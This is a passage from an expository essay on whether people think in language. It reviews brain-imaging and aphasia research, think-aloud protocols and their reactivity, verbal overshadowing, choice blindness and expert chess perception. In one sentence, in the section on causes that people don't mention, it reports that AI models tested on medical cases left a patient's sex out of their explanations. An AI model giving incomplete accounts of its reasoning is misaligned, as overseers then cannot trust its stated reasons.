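The multiple demand network responded more strongly to code than to the English problems, in both programming languages. The language network responded more strongly to the English problems. It responded no more strongly to ScratchJr than to made-up words. It did respond more strongly to Python than to made-up words, which is some evidence that it took part. But replacing the English names in the programs with Japanese ones made no difference, even for people who knew no Japanese. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that people paid little attention to what the names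 meant.

*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* found something similar in 15 programmers with at least five years of experience. The brain areas they used for code overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser extent, mathematics, but were distinct from the language network. Programmers can therefore read code line by line without relying mainly on the system they use to read English. So the presence of written symbols alongside difficult reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning was in a natural language.

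### Is language mainly for communication?

Fedorenko and colleagues cite these results as part of a broader argument that people use language mainly to communicate. They argue that if some kind of thought took place in language, it should be impossible without language and should always activate the language network. They find no clear example in adults of a kind of thought that meets either condition.

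They add that people can have good language skills and poor reasoning, as in some genetic disorders that cause intellectual disability. This shows that language isn't enough for reasoning, but it is little evidence about whether reasoning needs language, because something can be necessary without being enough on its own.

The rest of their argument concerns the design of languages. Common words tend to be short, which saves effort. Words that belong together tend to be close together in a sentence, which makes it easier to understand, and researchers have found this pattern in 37 languages. Ambiguity is useful in conversation because speakers can reuse short words and let the context make their meaning clear. It would be odd in a system designed for thinking, and this point also favours Fodor's inner code.

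This evidence makes it plausible that the needs of speakers and listeners shaped language, but a language that developed for conversation could still help someone think through a problem alone. Fedorenko and colleagues allow for this possibility. They accept that a word such as "nine" can compress an array of objects into one symbol, but point out that the digit 9 does the same.

Watumull (2024) replied directly in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*. He compares language to art, which can serve many purposes without being for any of them. In his view, language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them, and people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He draws on the philosophy of art and on the minimalist programme, an approach to grammar associated with Noam Chomsky.

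Watumull could be right that language has no single purpose, and what language is for is partly separate from what it does. But if language creates thoughts each time a person has them, it is hard to explain how S.A. and G.S. could discover new rules after losing so much grammar. His view fits the evidence better if language created certain ways of thinking earlier in their lives.

Baldo and colleagues disagree with Fedorenko on a more practical point. They claim that language supports reasoning when a problem requires slow, deliberate work, but not that reasoning is impossible without it. They cite a study in which five people with aphasia could still combine the shape of a room with a landmark to find a hidden object. This counts against Carruthers's theory, but the researchers who tested them thought that language probably helps healthy people with such tasks. Similarly, Lupyan's theory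 that labels sharpen categories could be true even if people can sort things without labels.

### Learning to reason before losing language

S.A. and the other patients had used language for decades before their brain damage. They may have needed words to learn arithmetic and then kept the skill after losing the words. Varley and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that number words may help children acquire number concepts.

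Some deaf children spend years with little or no language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues report that people with this history can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and causes, and build a rich knowledge of the world. Some aspects of their reasoning develop late, but language is one of the main ways children learn about the world, so the delay could come from missing information rather than from lacking a medium to think in.

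Baldo and colleagues describe a woman known as Chelsea, who was born with severe hearing loss and had no formal education or exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. Her family had no home-made sign system, though she used pointing and mime. She later learned many words but very little grammar, and one of her sentences was "The frogs are the boy holding".

Researchers tested her repeatedly between the ages of 32 and 41. She was average or better at spotting what was missing from pictures, copying patterns with blocks and putting puzzles together. On Raven's matrices, she solved all the items that required only completing a visual pattern, but only 20% of those that required working out relations. She was also consistently poor at arranging pictures into a story. When an examiner sat beside her, she could pick the picture that showed her own view of a scene but not the one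 that showed the examiner's.

Chelsea's parents and two sisters did well on the reasoning tests, though both parents had left school early. This makes poor schooling a less likely explanation for her results, but six or nine years of school is very different from none. School may also help more with abstract puzzles than with jigsaws. Her results still support the idea that language helps people develop some kinds of reasoning, and nothing in the scans of adults contradicts it.

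Training experiments support the same conclusion. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which children or other primates learned a word or symbol for an idea such as "same" and then solved problems about relations. They also cite recent evidence that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children, which makes it less likely that children reason in words and stop doing so later. However, a child could still learn an idea through a word and then use it without the word.

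### Inner speech is more than the language network

Low activity in the language network doesn't rule out every form of inner speech. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the network from two nearby areas, one that plans speech movements and one that recognises speech sounds. Neither area responds to meaning. Silently saying a full sentence should activate the language network, because it involves producing language, but silently repeating "seven, four" while doing a sum may rely mostly on the speech areas.

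This would help explain why the results of the scans and the suppression experiments seem to conflict. Repeating "the" makes it harder to remember instructions and intermediate results, while the language network shows little activity during logic and arithmetic. Kean and colleagues point out that repeating syllables mainly occupies the speech areas, so suppression experiments reveal little about whether people reason with word meanings and grammar. By the same reasoning, scans of the language network are weak evidence about whether people rehearse sounds to keep track of their place.

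Rehearsal alone can't easily explain Baldo's results, though. Two of her patients had a form of aphasia that leaves people able to repeat what they hear but understand little of it, and both were among the worst at card sorting. Baldo and colleagues suspect that these patients could no longer produce meaningful inner speech, but they call this speculation. Damage to neighbouring areas could also explain the scores.

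People with aphasia also differ in how much inner speech they report. In one study that Baldo and colleagues cite, 82% of patients whose main difficulty was producing speech said they could hear the intended word in their heads but could not say it. Jill Bolte Taylor, an American neuroanatomist who lost her language after a stroke, described a "dramatic silence" in her head. She could think in pictures but found it harder to reason through problems. A test of spoken language can't distinguish these two experiences, so S.A.'s failure to name any pictures aloud doesn't show whether he was silently saying digits to himself while doing sums.

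## Whether thinking aloud changes how people think

Unlike S.A., most people can explain how they do sums, and psychologists often ask people to say whatever comes to mind while they work on a problem. They call the record a think-aloud protocol. Watson collected an early one from the colleague who puzzled over the curved metal pan. The main worry about these protocols is reactivity, which means that reporting changes a person's thinking or performance. If people think differently when they talk, a protocol is a poor guide to how they think in silence.

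### Three kinds of talking

Behaviourism had left many psychologists suspicious of what people say about their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980) responded in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a theory of how people produce such reports. They assumed that people can report only what they are attending to or can still remember attending to. Short-term memory holds what they are attending to and has room for perhaps four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might at various moments hold 45, 7, a carried 3, 315 (7 × 45) and finally 765, and she could say any of these aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 just remembers that the answer is 7, so she has no intermediate step to report.

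On this theory, the effect of talking depends on how much work a person has to do before she can speak. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels:

- **Level 1: voicing words already in mind.** The speaker only adds sound. She should be as fast and as accurate as she would be in silence.
- **Level 2: putting nonverbal content into words.** Someone who is picturing a chessboard has to find names for what she sees. This should slow her down, and she may leave things out, but she should go through the same steps and do equally well.
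- **Level 3: explaining or selecting.** The experimenter asks for reasons, or for one kind of information, such as every traffic hazard a driver notices. The speaker has to produce or look for something she might otherwise have ignored, so her steps can change, and her accuracy with them.

At the first two levels, only translating thoughts into words should take extra time, so a delay when people think aloud would suggest that they weren't thinking in words to begin with. In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon describe, people saw pairs of letters that differed in size, colour, border and other features, and had to work out which feature mattered. The 40 who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. This fits Ericsson and Simon's expectation that people would compare the letters as pictures. In a study of mental multiplication,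 talking caused no reliable delay, as expected if people already hold the numbers as words, but that study had only one participant.

The test isn't decisive, because a delay could result from either wordless thought or highly condensed inner speech. Speech is slow, and a person whose inner speech is condensed in the way Fernyhough describes would also need time to expand it into something she could say.

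It is also hard to say what result would refute the theory, because Ericsson and Simon suggest using any change in performance as a clue to how people were doing the task. In one of Ericsson's experiments, people slid numbered tiles into a target arrangement. Those who thought aloud needed more moves on the first several puzzles, apparently because the silent group planned further ahead. But the silent group also worked alone and typed their moves into a computer, while the talkers told an experimenter which tile to move. Ericsson and Simon accept that the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

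### Turning speech into data

To use a protocol, researchers have to convert it into a list of steps. The Game of 24 is a convenient example. A player gets four numbers and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 9. An invented protocol and its coding might look like this:

| What the player says | Code | Numbers left |
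|---|---|---|
| "Nine and five, fourteen" | Add 9 and 5 | 2, 3, 14 |
| "Times two, twenty-eight" | Multiply 14 by 2 | 3, 28 |
| "Take away three... twenty-five. No." | Subtract 3 from 28; dead end | 25 |
| "Um, six times four" | Return to the start; set a subgoal of making 6 and 4 | 2, 3, 5, 9 |
| "Two threes are six" | Multiply 2 by 3 | 5, 6, 9 |
| "Nine minus five. Got it!" | Subtract 5 from 9; multiply 6 by 4 | 24 |

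The codes show that the player first worked forwards from the numbers and then backwards from the answer, which her score alone would not reveal. Some of the coding is guesswork, because she never says that nine minus five is four or that she multiplied four by six, and the coder has to infer both steps from "Got it!" The table also has no code for a remark such as "there must be some multiplication in this", which would reveal something about her thinking.

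Researchers usually have two people code some of the same protocols separately and measure how often they agree. In *The Use of Verbal Protocols in the Study of Insight* (Fleck and Weisberg, 2003), coders classified how people solved three puzzles: by logic, calculation, picturing or drawing the problem, or trial and error. The coders agreed on 81% to 92% of cases, depending on the puzzle.

Ericsson and Simon argue that the player's unprompted "six times four" is better evidence of a subgoal than an answer to a question. If an experimenter asks "did you use a subgoal?", the player can say yes without remembering what she did, and she may start looking for subgoals in the next puzzle because she has learned from the question that they matter. Hurlburt's interviewers avoid asking "were you talking to yourself?" for much the same reason.

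### The average effect

In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined the results of 94 studies of people who reported their thoughts while doing a task. They found that plain thinking aloud did not change performance, while requests for additional information, such as explanations, improved it, according to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019). Ericsson and Simon had predicted roughly this three decades earlier. Ericsson co-wrote both papers, but others have also found that thinking aloud has little effect. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) reports two studies, with 201 people in all, in which thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on questions designed to tempt people into a wrong answer.

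Thinking aloud seems to change people's thinking little even when they have no task. When 111 people alternated between voicing their stream of thought and following it silently, for 15 minutes at a time, they changed topic about equally often either way.

An average effect near zero can hide real effects on individual tasks. Suppose thinking aloud raises the share of problems people solve by ten percentage points on one task and lowers it by ten on another. If equal numbers of people do each task, the average effect is zero. Someone who relied on that average would trust the protocols from both tasks, even though talking had changed how people worked.

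There are signs that thinking aloud can change how people think. In 1989 Russo, Johnson and Stephens tested four dissimilar tasks and found that thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of them, simple addition and choosing between gambles. People chose better gambles when they talked, perhaps because talking motivated them to do the multiplication needed to compare the options. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check each task for such effects instead of relying on a theory to rule them out, which seems right.

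The effect can also depend on who is thinking aloud. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud during Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion test that Baldo's patients took, gained an average of 11 IQ points. Younger adults did not improve. Thinking aloud also made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The researchers suspected that it helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this when they tested it.

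These results help a little in choosing between theories of inner speech. Watson and Fodor would both expect talking aloud to change reasoning little, which is consistent with the small average effect. Clark's view of words as tools suggests that talking aloud should help on hard tasks, and the improvement in older adults is one of the few signs of this. But people in the silent groups could still talk to themselves silently, so they may already have had most of the benefit.

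### Puzzles that depend on insight

The best-known evidence against Ericsson and Simon comes from insight problems, puzzles on which people get stuck and then may suddenly see the answer. In one, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor looks at the boy and says "this child is my son". People who assume that the doctor is a man get stuck, until they realize that she is the boy's mother. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, suspected that people solve these problems partly through a search of memory that they can't observe or describe. Talking might keep their attention on ideas they can already put into words and away from the one they need.

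In their first experiment, students worked on each of six insight problems for two minutes, stopped for a minute and a half, and then went back to work. During the break, some wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and the others did a crossword. The students who wrote about their strategies solved 36% of the problems in total, and the crossword group solved 46%. A second experiment gave similar results, and students who worked without interruption did about as well as the crossword group, so writing about strategies seems to have caused the difference by lowering performance.

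Writing down strategies comes close to Level 3, where Ericsson and Simon already expected changes. Schooler and colleagues therefore also tested plain thinking aloud. Students who thought aloud did markedly worse than silent students on three insight problems but no worse on three logic puzzles of similar difficulty. When the team repeated the experiment, the gap was 35 percentage points on the insight problems and less than two on the logic puzzles. Tiredness or distraction from talking does not easily explain this, since either should have affected both kinds of problem.

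Schooler and colleagues tested whether talkers did worse because they were embarrassed to abandon an approach once they had said it aloud. They gave some students a hint that they might be stuck in one way of seeing the problem and should try another. With the hint, talkers still did 22 points worse than silent students on the insight problems, but now they also did 29 points worse on the logic puzzles. The researchers think the hint made students treat the logic puzzles as though they needed insight. That is possible, but they had not predicted it. Talking, solving the puzzle and repeatedly checking whether they were on the wrong track may simply have been too much to do at once.

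Later studies mostly have not found the effect. Fleck and Weisberg had 45 students think aloud and 22 work silently on three insight problems, one of which Schooler's team had also used. The two groups solved each problem about equally often, and on one problem those thinking aloud were faster. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but a gap of 35 points should usually have shown up.

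*Verbalization and problem solving*, by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, offers a convincing explanation for the original result. At least two of Schooler's three insight problems were largely spatial, such as turning a triangle of coins to face the other way by moving only three of them, while his logic puzzles were mostly verbal. The experiment may therefore have compared spatial problems with verbal ones rather than insight with ordinary reasoning.

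To separate the two, Gilhooly and colleagues gave 80 students 32 problems, eight each of verbal insight, spatial insight, verbal ordinary and spatial ordinary. In one verbal insight problem, lilies double in number every day and will cover a lake in 60 days, and students had to work out when they will cover half of it (day 59). The spatial insight problems included the coin triangle. The ordinary problems included working out from statements which suspect committed a crime (verbal) and moving a stack of discs between pegs (spatial). Half the students thought aloud, after practising on both insight and ordinary problems.

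The talkers had a lower success rate than the silent students on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. Whether a problem needed insight made no difference. Talking slightly hurt performance on the spatial problems and slightly helped on the verbal ones, so the two effects cancelled out and talking had no reliable effect across all the problems. Only three of the 32 problems showed a reliable difference on their own, but the opposite effects are clear across the two groups of problems.

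This result supports the idea that people solve spatial problems nonverbally and lose something when they have to describe their thinking. It also counts against Ericsson and Simon's expectation that putting thoughts into words would slow people down but not reduce the number of correct answers. They could reply that the students had only four minutes for each problem, so those slowed down by talking might have run out of time. An experiment with no time limit would be a better test.

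### Describing a face

Schooler had studied memory for faces before he turned to insight problems. In a 1990 study by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed US states and their capitals. When they later tried to pick the robber out of a set of photographs, the success rate was 25 percentage points lower among those who had described him. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. In *Skimming the surface*, Lane and Schooler (2004) attribute it to a shift of attention towards features that are easy to name, such as the nose, and away from the relations between features, which are hard to describe but important for recognising someone.

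Later studies usually found smaller effects, and some found none. In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore had 31 laboratories repeat the experiment with the same video and photographs, following plans they had registered in advance. The shared instructions mistakenly reversed two steps, so participants described the robber straight after the video and then spent 20 minutes on a crossword before seeing the photographs. Describing him lowered the success rate by only 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2).

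After one laboratory noticed the error, 22 laboratories repeated the experiment in the intended order, with the crossword first and the description immediately before the photographs. The drop was now 16 points, with an interval from 12 to 20, and every laboratory found an effect in the same direction. Schooler (2014) remarked that he could not lose by taking part. He had previously argued both that verbal overshadowing was real and that it had weakened over the years, so any outcome would support an effect he had endorsed.

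The replication shows that the effect exists and that its size depends on timing, but it doesn't show that describing a face damages the memory of it. Among participants who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely than the others to say he wasn't among the photographs, rather than pick the wrong man. Describing him may have made people more cautious about picking anyone. The robber was in every set of photographs, so caution could only lower their scores. Alogna and colleagues suggest also using sets without him, where caution would improve scores but a damaged memory would not.

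Verbal overshadowing of faces is only indirect evidence about thinking aloud. The participants were told to spend five minutes describing one thing from memory, whereas someone thinking aloud reports whatever she is attending to. Describing something doesn't always harm visual memory, either. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Freund in which people who described a scene while looking at it were better at recognising it later.

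### Explaining to oneself

Schooler's results suggest that putting thoughts into words can interfere with thinking, but teachers have long asked students to explain their reasoning because they expect it to help. Ericsson and Simon discuss an experiment by Gagné and Smith in which people practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Those who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than the others. They also did much better on a later, harder puzzle with six discs, when they no longer had to give reasons.

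Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment with a group who had to think of a reason for each move without saying it. That group improved as much as the group who spoke, so the benefit seems to come from having to find a reason rather than from saying it aloud.

The American psychologist Michelene Chi made this into a theory of learning. She and her colleagues reported in 1994 that asking students to explain a text to themselves improved their understanding of it. Chi later described self-explanation as a way for students both to draw conclusions that the text leaves out and to repair their mistaken ideas. A student who reads that one side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs might work out that the blood has to return to the heart before it goes round the body. If she had believed that blood goes straight from the lungs to the muscles, she might then notice the conflict.

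The Psychologist reports that Kiran Bisra and her team combined 64 studies of self-explanation and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student asked to explain would do better than about 71% of those who were not. In most of the studies, students wrote their explanations down. Writing itself probably isn't the cause, because in one experiment students who had to explain the material did better on a later test than students who used the same kind of text box to take notes.

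Explanation doesn't always help. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated strawberry jams after tasting them. The ratings of people who only tasted the jams agreed quite well with those of professional tasters. People who first wrote down reasons for their preferences gave ratings that closely matched those reasons but agreed little with the professionals' ratings. They seem to have judged the jams by whatever was easy to put into words. People may not be able to find and state good reasons for preferring one jam to another, as they can for their moves in a puzzle with discs.

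Chi's results are compatible with Ericsson and Simon's theory, which predicts that people think differently when they have to explain themselves. Teachers who ask for explanations want that change, but it is a serious problem for researchers who want to know how students think when nobody asks them to explain. A clear explanation may describe reasoning that the request produced.

People may drift from reporting their thoughts to explaining them without being asked. Choi and Arguello had people think aloud while they searched online to learn about a complex topic, then asked whether talking had affected how they worked. Participants described 21 different influences, some good and some bad. People can easily be wrong about what affected their work, but their answers suggest that the experience of thinking aloud during a long, open-ended task can differ a good deal from the passive reporting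 Ericsson and Simon had in mind.

### Thousands of protocols at once

Coding think-aloud protocols by hand takes so long that the classic studies often had only a handful of participants, too few to reliably detect a small effect of talking or to show how widely people differed. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used software to transcribe the recordings and language models to code them. This let them recruit 640 people to think aloud online while playing the Game of 24, with up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud.

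The language models turned each transcript into a graph much like the table above, with a point for every set of remaining numbers and a line for every operation. Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand for comparison. All seven language models agreed with them less than they agreed with each other, though the best model came fairly close. The two researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each to code the 50 transcripts, so one person would need more than 800 hours to code all 4,947 usable ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the team chose, coded them in under two hours for $74.

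People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, and people who did not solved 53%. If talking had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, which falls just short of the usual standard for a reliable difference. The talkers were reliably slower, averaging 125 seconds against 118. This delay of about 6% is far less than the 50% in Karpf's experiment with letters, which makes sense if most people already do arithmetic in words. The silent group had only 60 people, too few to tell whether talking also lowers accuracy slightly.

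Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether talking changed which problems people found hard. If talking had led people to use a different method, some problems should have become relatively easier and others relatively harder. Success rates across problems correlated at 0.79 between talkers and silent players, close to the 0.83 between two random groups of talkers. This check is more informative than comparing averages, because effects that cancel out in an average would still change the pattern across problems. It can't rule out every change of method, since two methods might make the same problems hard.

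The protocols also showed why people failed. Players solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Almost half of those who got a division problem wrong never mentioned trying to divide. Most of them probably hadn't thought of it, though some may have considered it silently.

Other findings depended on which language model coded the protocols. According to Claude's coding, people set a subgoal in only 9% of attempts, and those who set exactly one succeeded more often than those who set none (65% against 53%). This pattern was weaker or disappeared when the team used two other language models, which made more coding errors. Studies that code protocols automatically should therefore report, as this one did, whether their conclusions hold when a different model does the coding.

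Researchers have begun to use think-aloud data to build theories as well as to describe behaviour. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) uses both what people do and what they say while thinking to search automatically for models of their thinking. Two people can make the same choice for different reasons, so their words could help distinguish between models that predict behaviour equally well.

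Larger samples don't help when people say nothing useful. Wurgaft's team told participants to say everything that went through their minds, and used software that reminded them to keep talking when they went quiet. Even so, the team discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, nearly a fifth, because they contained nothing relevant to the problem.

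## What verbal reports leave out

The completeness of a verbal report is the degree to which it includes what produced the result. A report can be incomplete even when it is free of reactivity, meaning that talking didn't change the person's thinking. For example, a player in the Game of 24 who says "six times four" may be thinking just as she would in silence, but the recording doesn't show why she thought of 6 and 4 instead of 8 and 3.

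Ericsson and Simon expect verbal reports to be incomplete for several reasons. People who are asked later may have forgotten. While they are working, they may be too busy to speak, and people tend to fall silent when a problem gets hard. They may also never have attended to the information. For example, someone asked for her mother's maiden name knows it at once, but if asked how she found it, she can only say that it came to her.

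Ericsson and Simon describe a fairly direct test of whether verbal reports are complete. People learned a rule for sorting items, wrote it down and sorted a test set. A week later they sorted the set again using only what they had written, and strangers sorted it using the same notes. People's second attempts agreed better with the strangers' sorting than with their own first attempts, so they had originally known something they didn't write down. All the attempts were quite similar, though, so the missing part was probably small.

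The comparison with models depends on what kind of process verbal reports leave out. Recalling a name is fast and seems to involve no long series of steps, and a transformer can also do a lot in one forward pass without writing anything. If people could carry out a long chain of reasoning, with each step using the result of the last, and be unable to report any of it, that would be more surprising, and their reports would be a poor guide even to their hardest thinking.

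### Causes that people don't mention

In 1931 the American psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that people easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and that each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord moving as he wandered around the room. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds.

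When Maier asked how they had got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may have been guessing. Before giving the real hint, Maier had shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the real hint had not. According to Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018), Landrum replicated the effect of the unnoticed hint in 1990.

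Maier's participants could not report where the idea of a pendulum came from. The process that produced it was probably short, since seeing a cord swing could bring a pendulum to mind in a single step. Once they had the idea, they could explain what they were going to do with the weight and why.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for similar failures in everyday judgements. They had 81 students memorise word pairs and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right, because about half of these answers would have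 come up without the pairs, and nobody can tell which ones.

In another study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by choosing a cause that sounds plausible. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby or of her messy crib. Removing these passages did not detectably change how moved the students were. Yet students who had read the passages mostly said the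 descriptions had increased the emotional impact, and students who had not read them predicted almost exactly the same pattern. An outsider could therefore have supplied everything in the readers' reports about themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies all involved quick associations, preferences or impressions, so none of them showed people working through a long argument without being aware of it. Even a small omission can still be serious for someone checking a decision. The models that Bürger and colleagues tested on medical cases left out the influence of the patient's sex, much as the shoppers left out position.

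### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group had overlooked a cause, but they usually couldn't show that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these trials, he secretly handed them the rejected photograph instead.

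People noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. Overall, they noticed at most 26%, including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Some people justified the swapped photograph by a feature that only the new face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the woman's smile when the new face looked solemn, so some trace of the real choice had survived. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs equally confident, detailed and emotional.

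According to The Psychologist, Johansson thinks the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss such swaps when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, and that confidence and detail are poor signs of a true explanation. It doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when nobody swaps the photographs. True and false explanations may sound alike because there are only so many things to say about a face. The choices were also quick. Some participants had only two seconds to look at each pair, and most of them felt that this was enough. Someone who had reasoned for several minutes before choosing could have compared the conclusions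 she remembered with the photograph in her hand, and might have been harder to fool.

### Reports made during the task

In 1980, Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that researchers in most of the studies had asked for the wrong information, and too late. A question such as "Why did you take more shock than average?" invites people to theorize, and they can answer it without trying to remember what they were thinking. Some questions were about things that had never been in anyone's memory, such as which detergent a student would have named if she hadn't learned the words "ocean" and "moon."

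They also point out that Nisbett and Wilson agree people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Think-aloud protocols are supposed to record these things. When people speak before they act, their words and actions usually match. In an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule for sorting each card and then placed it. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

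This is a good answer to the findings about invented reasons, and it would also apply to choice blindness. A person explaining why she chose the photograph in her hand is not thinking aloud, so her mistakes are weak evidence about the accuracy of people who are thinking aloud.

Ericsson and Simon's defense of think-aloud reports is weaker against the findings about omissions. A shopper who thought aloud while comparing stockings would probably talk about the feel of the fabric and never mention the stockings' position, even if it influenced her choice, because she never attended to it. Everything she said could still be true. Ericsson and Simon accept that this happens, and they quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is reliable "only for what it positively contains".

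Maier's experiment falls somewhere in between. Ericsson and Simon note that everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who left it out may have had it in mind too briefly to remember it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why other people credited a hint that had not helped them.

### Feelings of getting close

A person who can't list her steps might still be able to tell that she is getting somewhere. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, had students mark a line from "cold" to "hot" every 15 seconds to show how close they felt to a solution. Some of the problems were school algebra. Others were insight puzzles, such as how a prisoner escaped from a tower with a rope half as long as he needed by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. (He split it lengthwise.)

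On algebra problems that the students solved, their ratings tended to rise gradually. On insight puzzles, the ratings stayed low for longer and then jumped when the answer came. The students were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked five problems of each kind by how likely they thought they were to solve them. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction, their rankings scored 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight puzzles, too close to zero to count as prediction. They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%.

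In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, Kiyokawa and Dienes describe two explanations of insight. People may solve these puzzles by a special process that they aren't aware of, or in the same way as any other problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe's ratings seem to favour the special process, but people could give the same ratings without it. For example, someone looking for a lost glove is fully aware of looking, but has no idea how close she is until she sees it.

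Even if the process is hidden, these puzzles give little reason to think it is long. Metcalfe and Wiebe tried to choose puzzles that needed hardly any work beyond a single idea. For example, once someone realizes that a rope can be divided along its length, they have almost nothing left to work out.

In an experiment published in 1937, Durkin had people think aloud while they solved block puzzles. Both sides cite it. Schooler and colleagues treat it as evidence of insight processes that people can't report. Ericsson and Simon draw the opposite conclusion, because the think-aloud records always contained the background to ideas that had seemed to come from nowhere. Durkin wrote that a sudden insight "can always be found to have developed gradually". The passages that Ericsson and Simon quote support their reading, and also suggest that a record made at the time can contain steps that the solver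 no longer notices when the answer arrives.

### What chess players see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. World-class players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts did, but they turned to the promising ones much sooner. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, had made more progress on a position after five seconds than a strong amateur had after fifteen minutes. Ericsson and Simon add that when players recognise a move directly, they often don't say what led them to it.

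De Groot also found that masters could rebuild a position from a real game after looking at it for five seconds. They lost this ability when the pieces were placed at random, so they don't simply have better memories. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) had three players, from a novice to a master, copy positions they could see and rebuild others from memory. Chase and Simon used the players' glances at the board and pauses to work out which pieces the players treated as a group. On their account, a master can hold no more items in mind than anyone else, but each item is a familiar group of pieces. Mental abacus users seem to do something similar with columns of beads.

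The part missing from a chess player's report is mostly the fast recognition that suggests a move. The player still has to check what happens if she takes the pawn, the bishop takes back and her rook gives check. Each step depends on the one before, and players can say these steps aloud.

Practice can remove intermediate steps from a verbal report. A chess master may see at a glance a pattern that took him ten minutes to work out as a boy. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes it run about ten times faster but makes its intermediate stages harder to inspect. In an experiment by Dean and Martin, people learned pairs of items, often by linking them through something they had learned earlier. After ten extra rounds of practice, they reported fewer of these links. An expert's report can therefore leave out long reasoning that the expert no longer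 needs to do, even though a listener would need it to understand why a move is good.

### Leaving a problem alone

The most promising anecdotal evidence for long hidden reasoning comes from people who had stopped working on a problem. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that, as he stepped onto an omnibus during a trip, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his thoughts just before had seemed to lead to the idea. Many scientists and writers have told similar stories, and some psychologists concluded that the mind continues to work on a problem unconsciously, a process called incubation.

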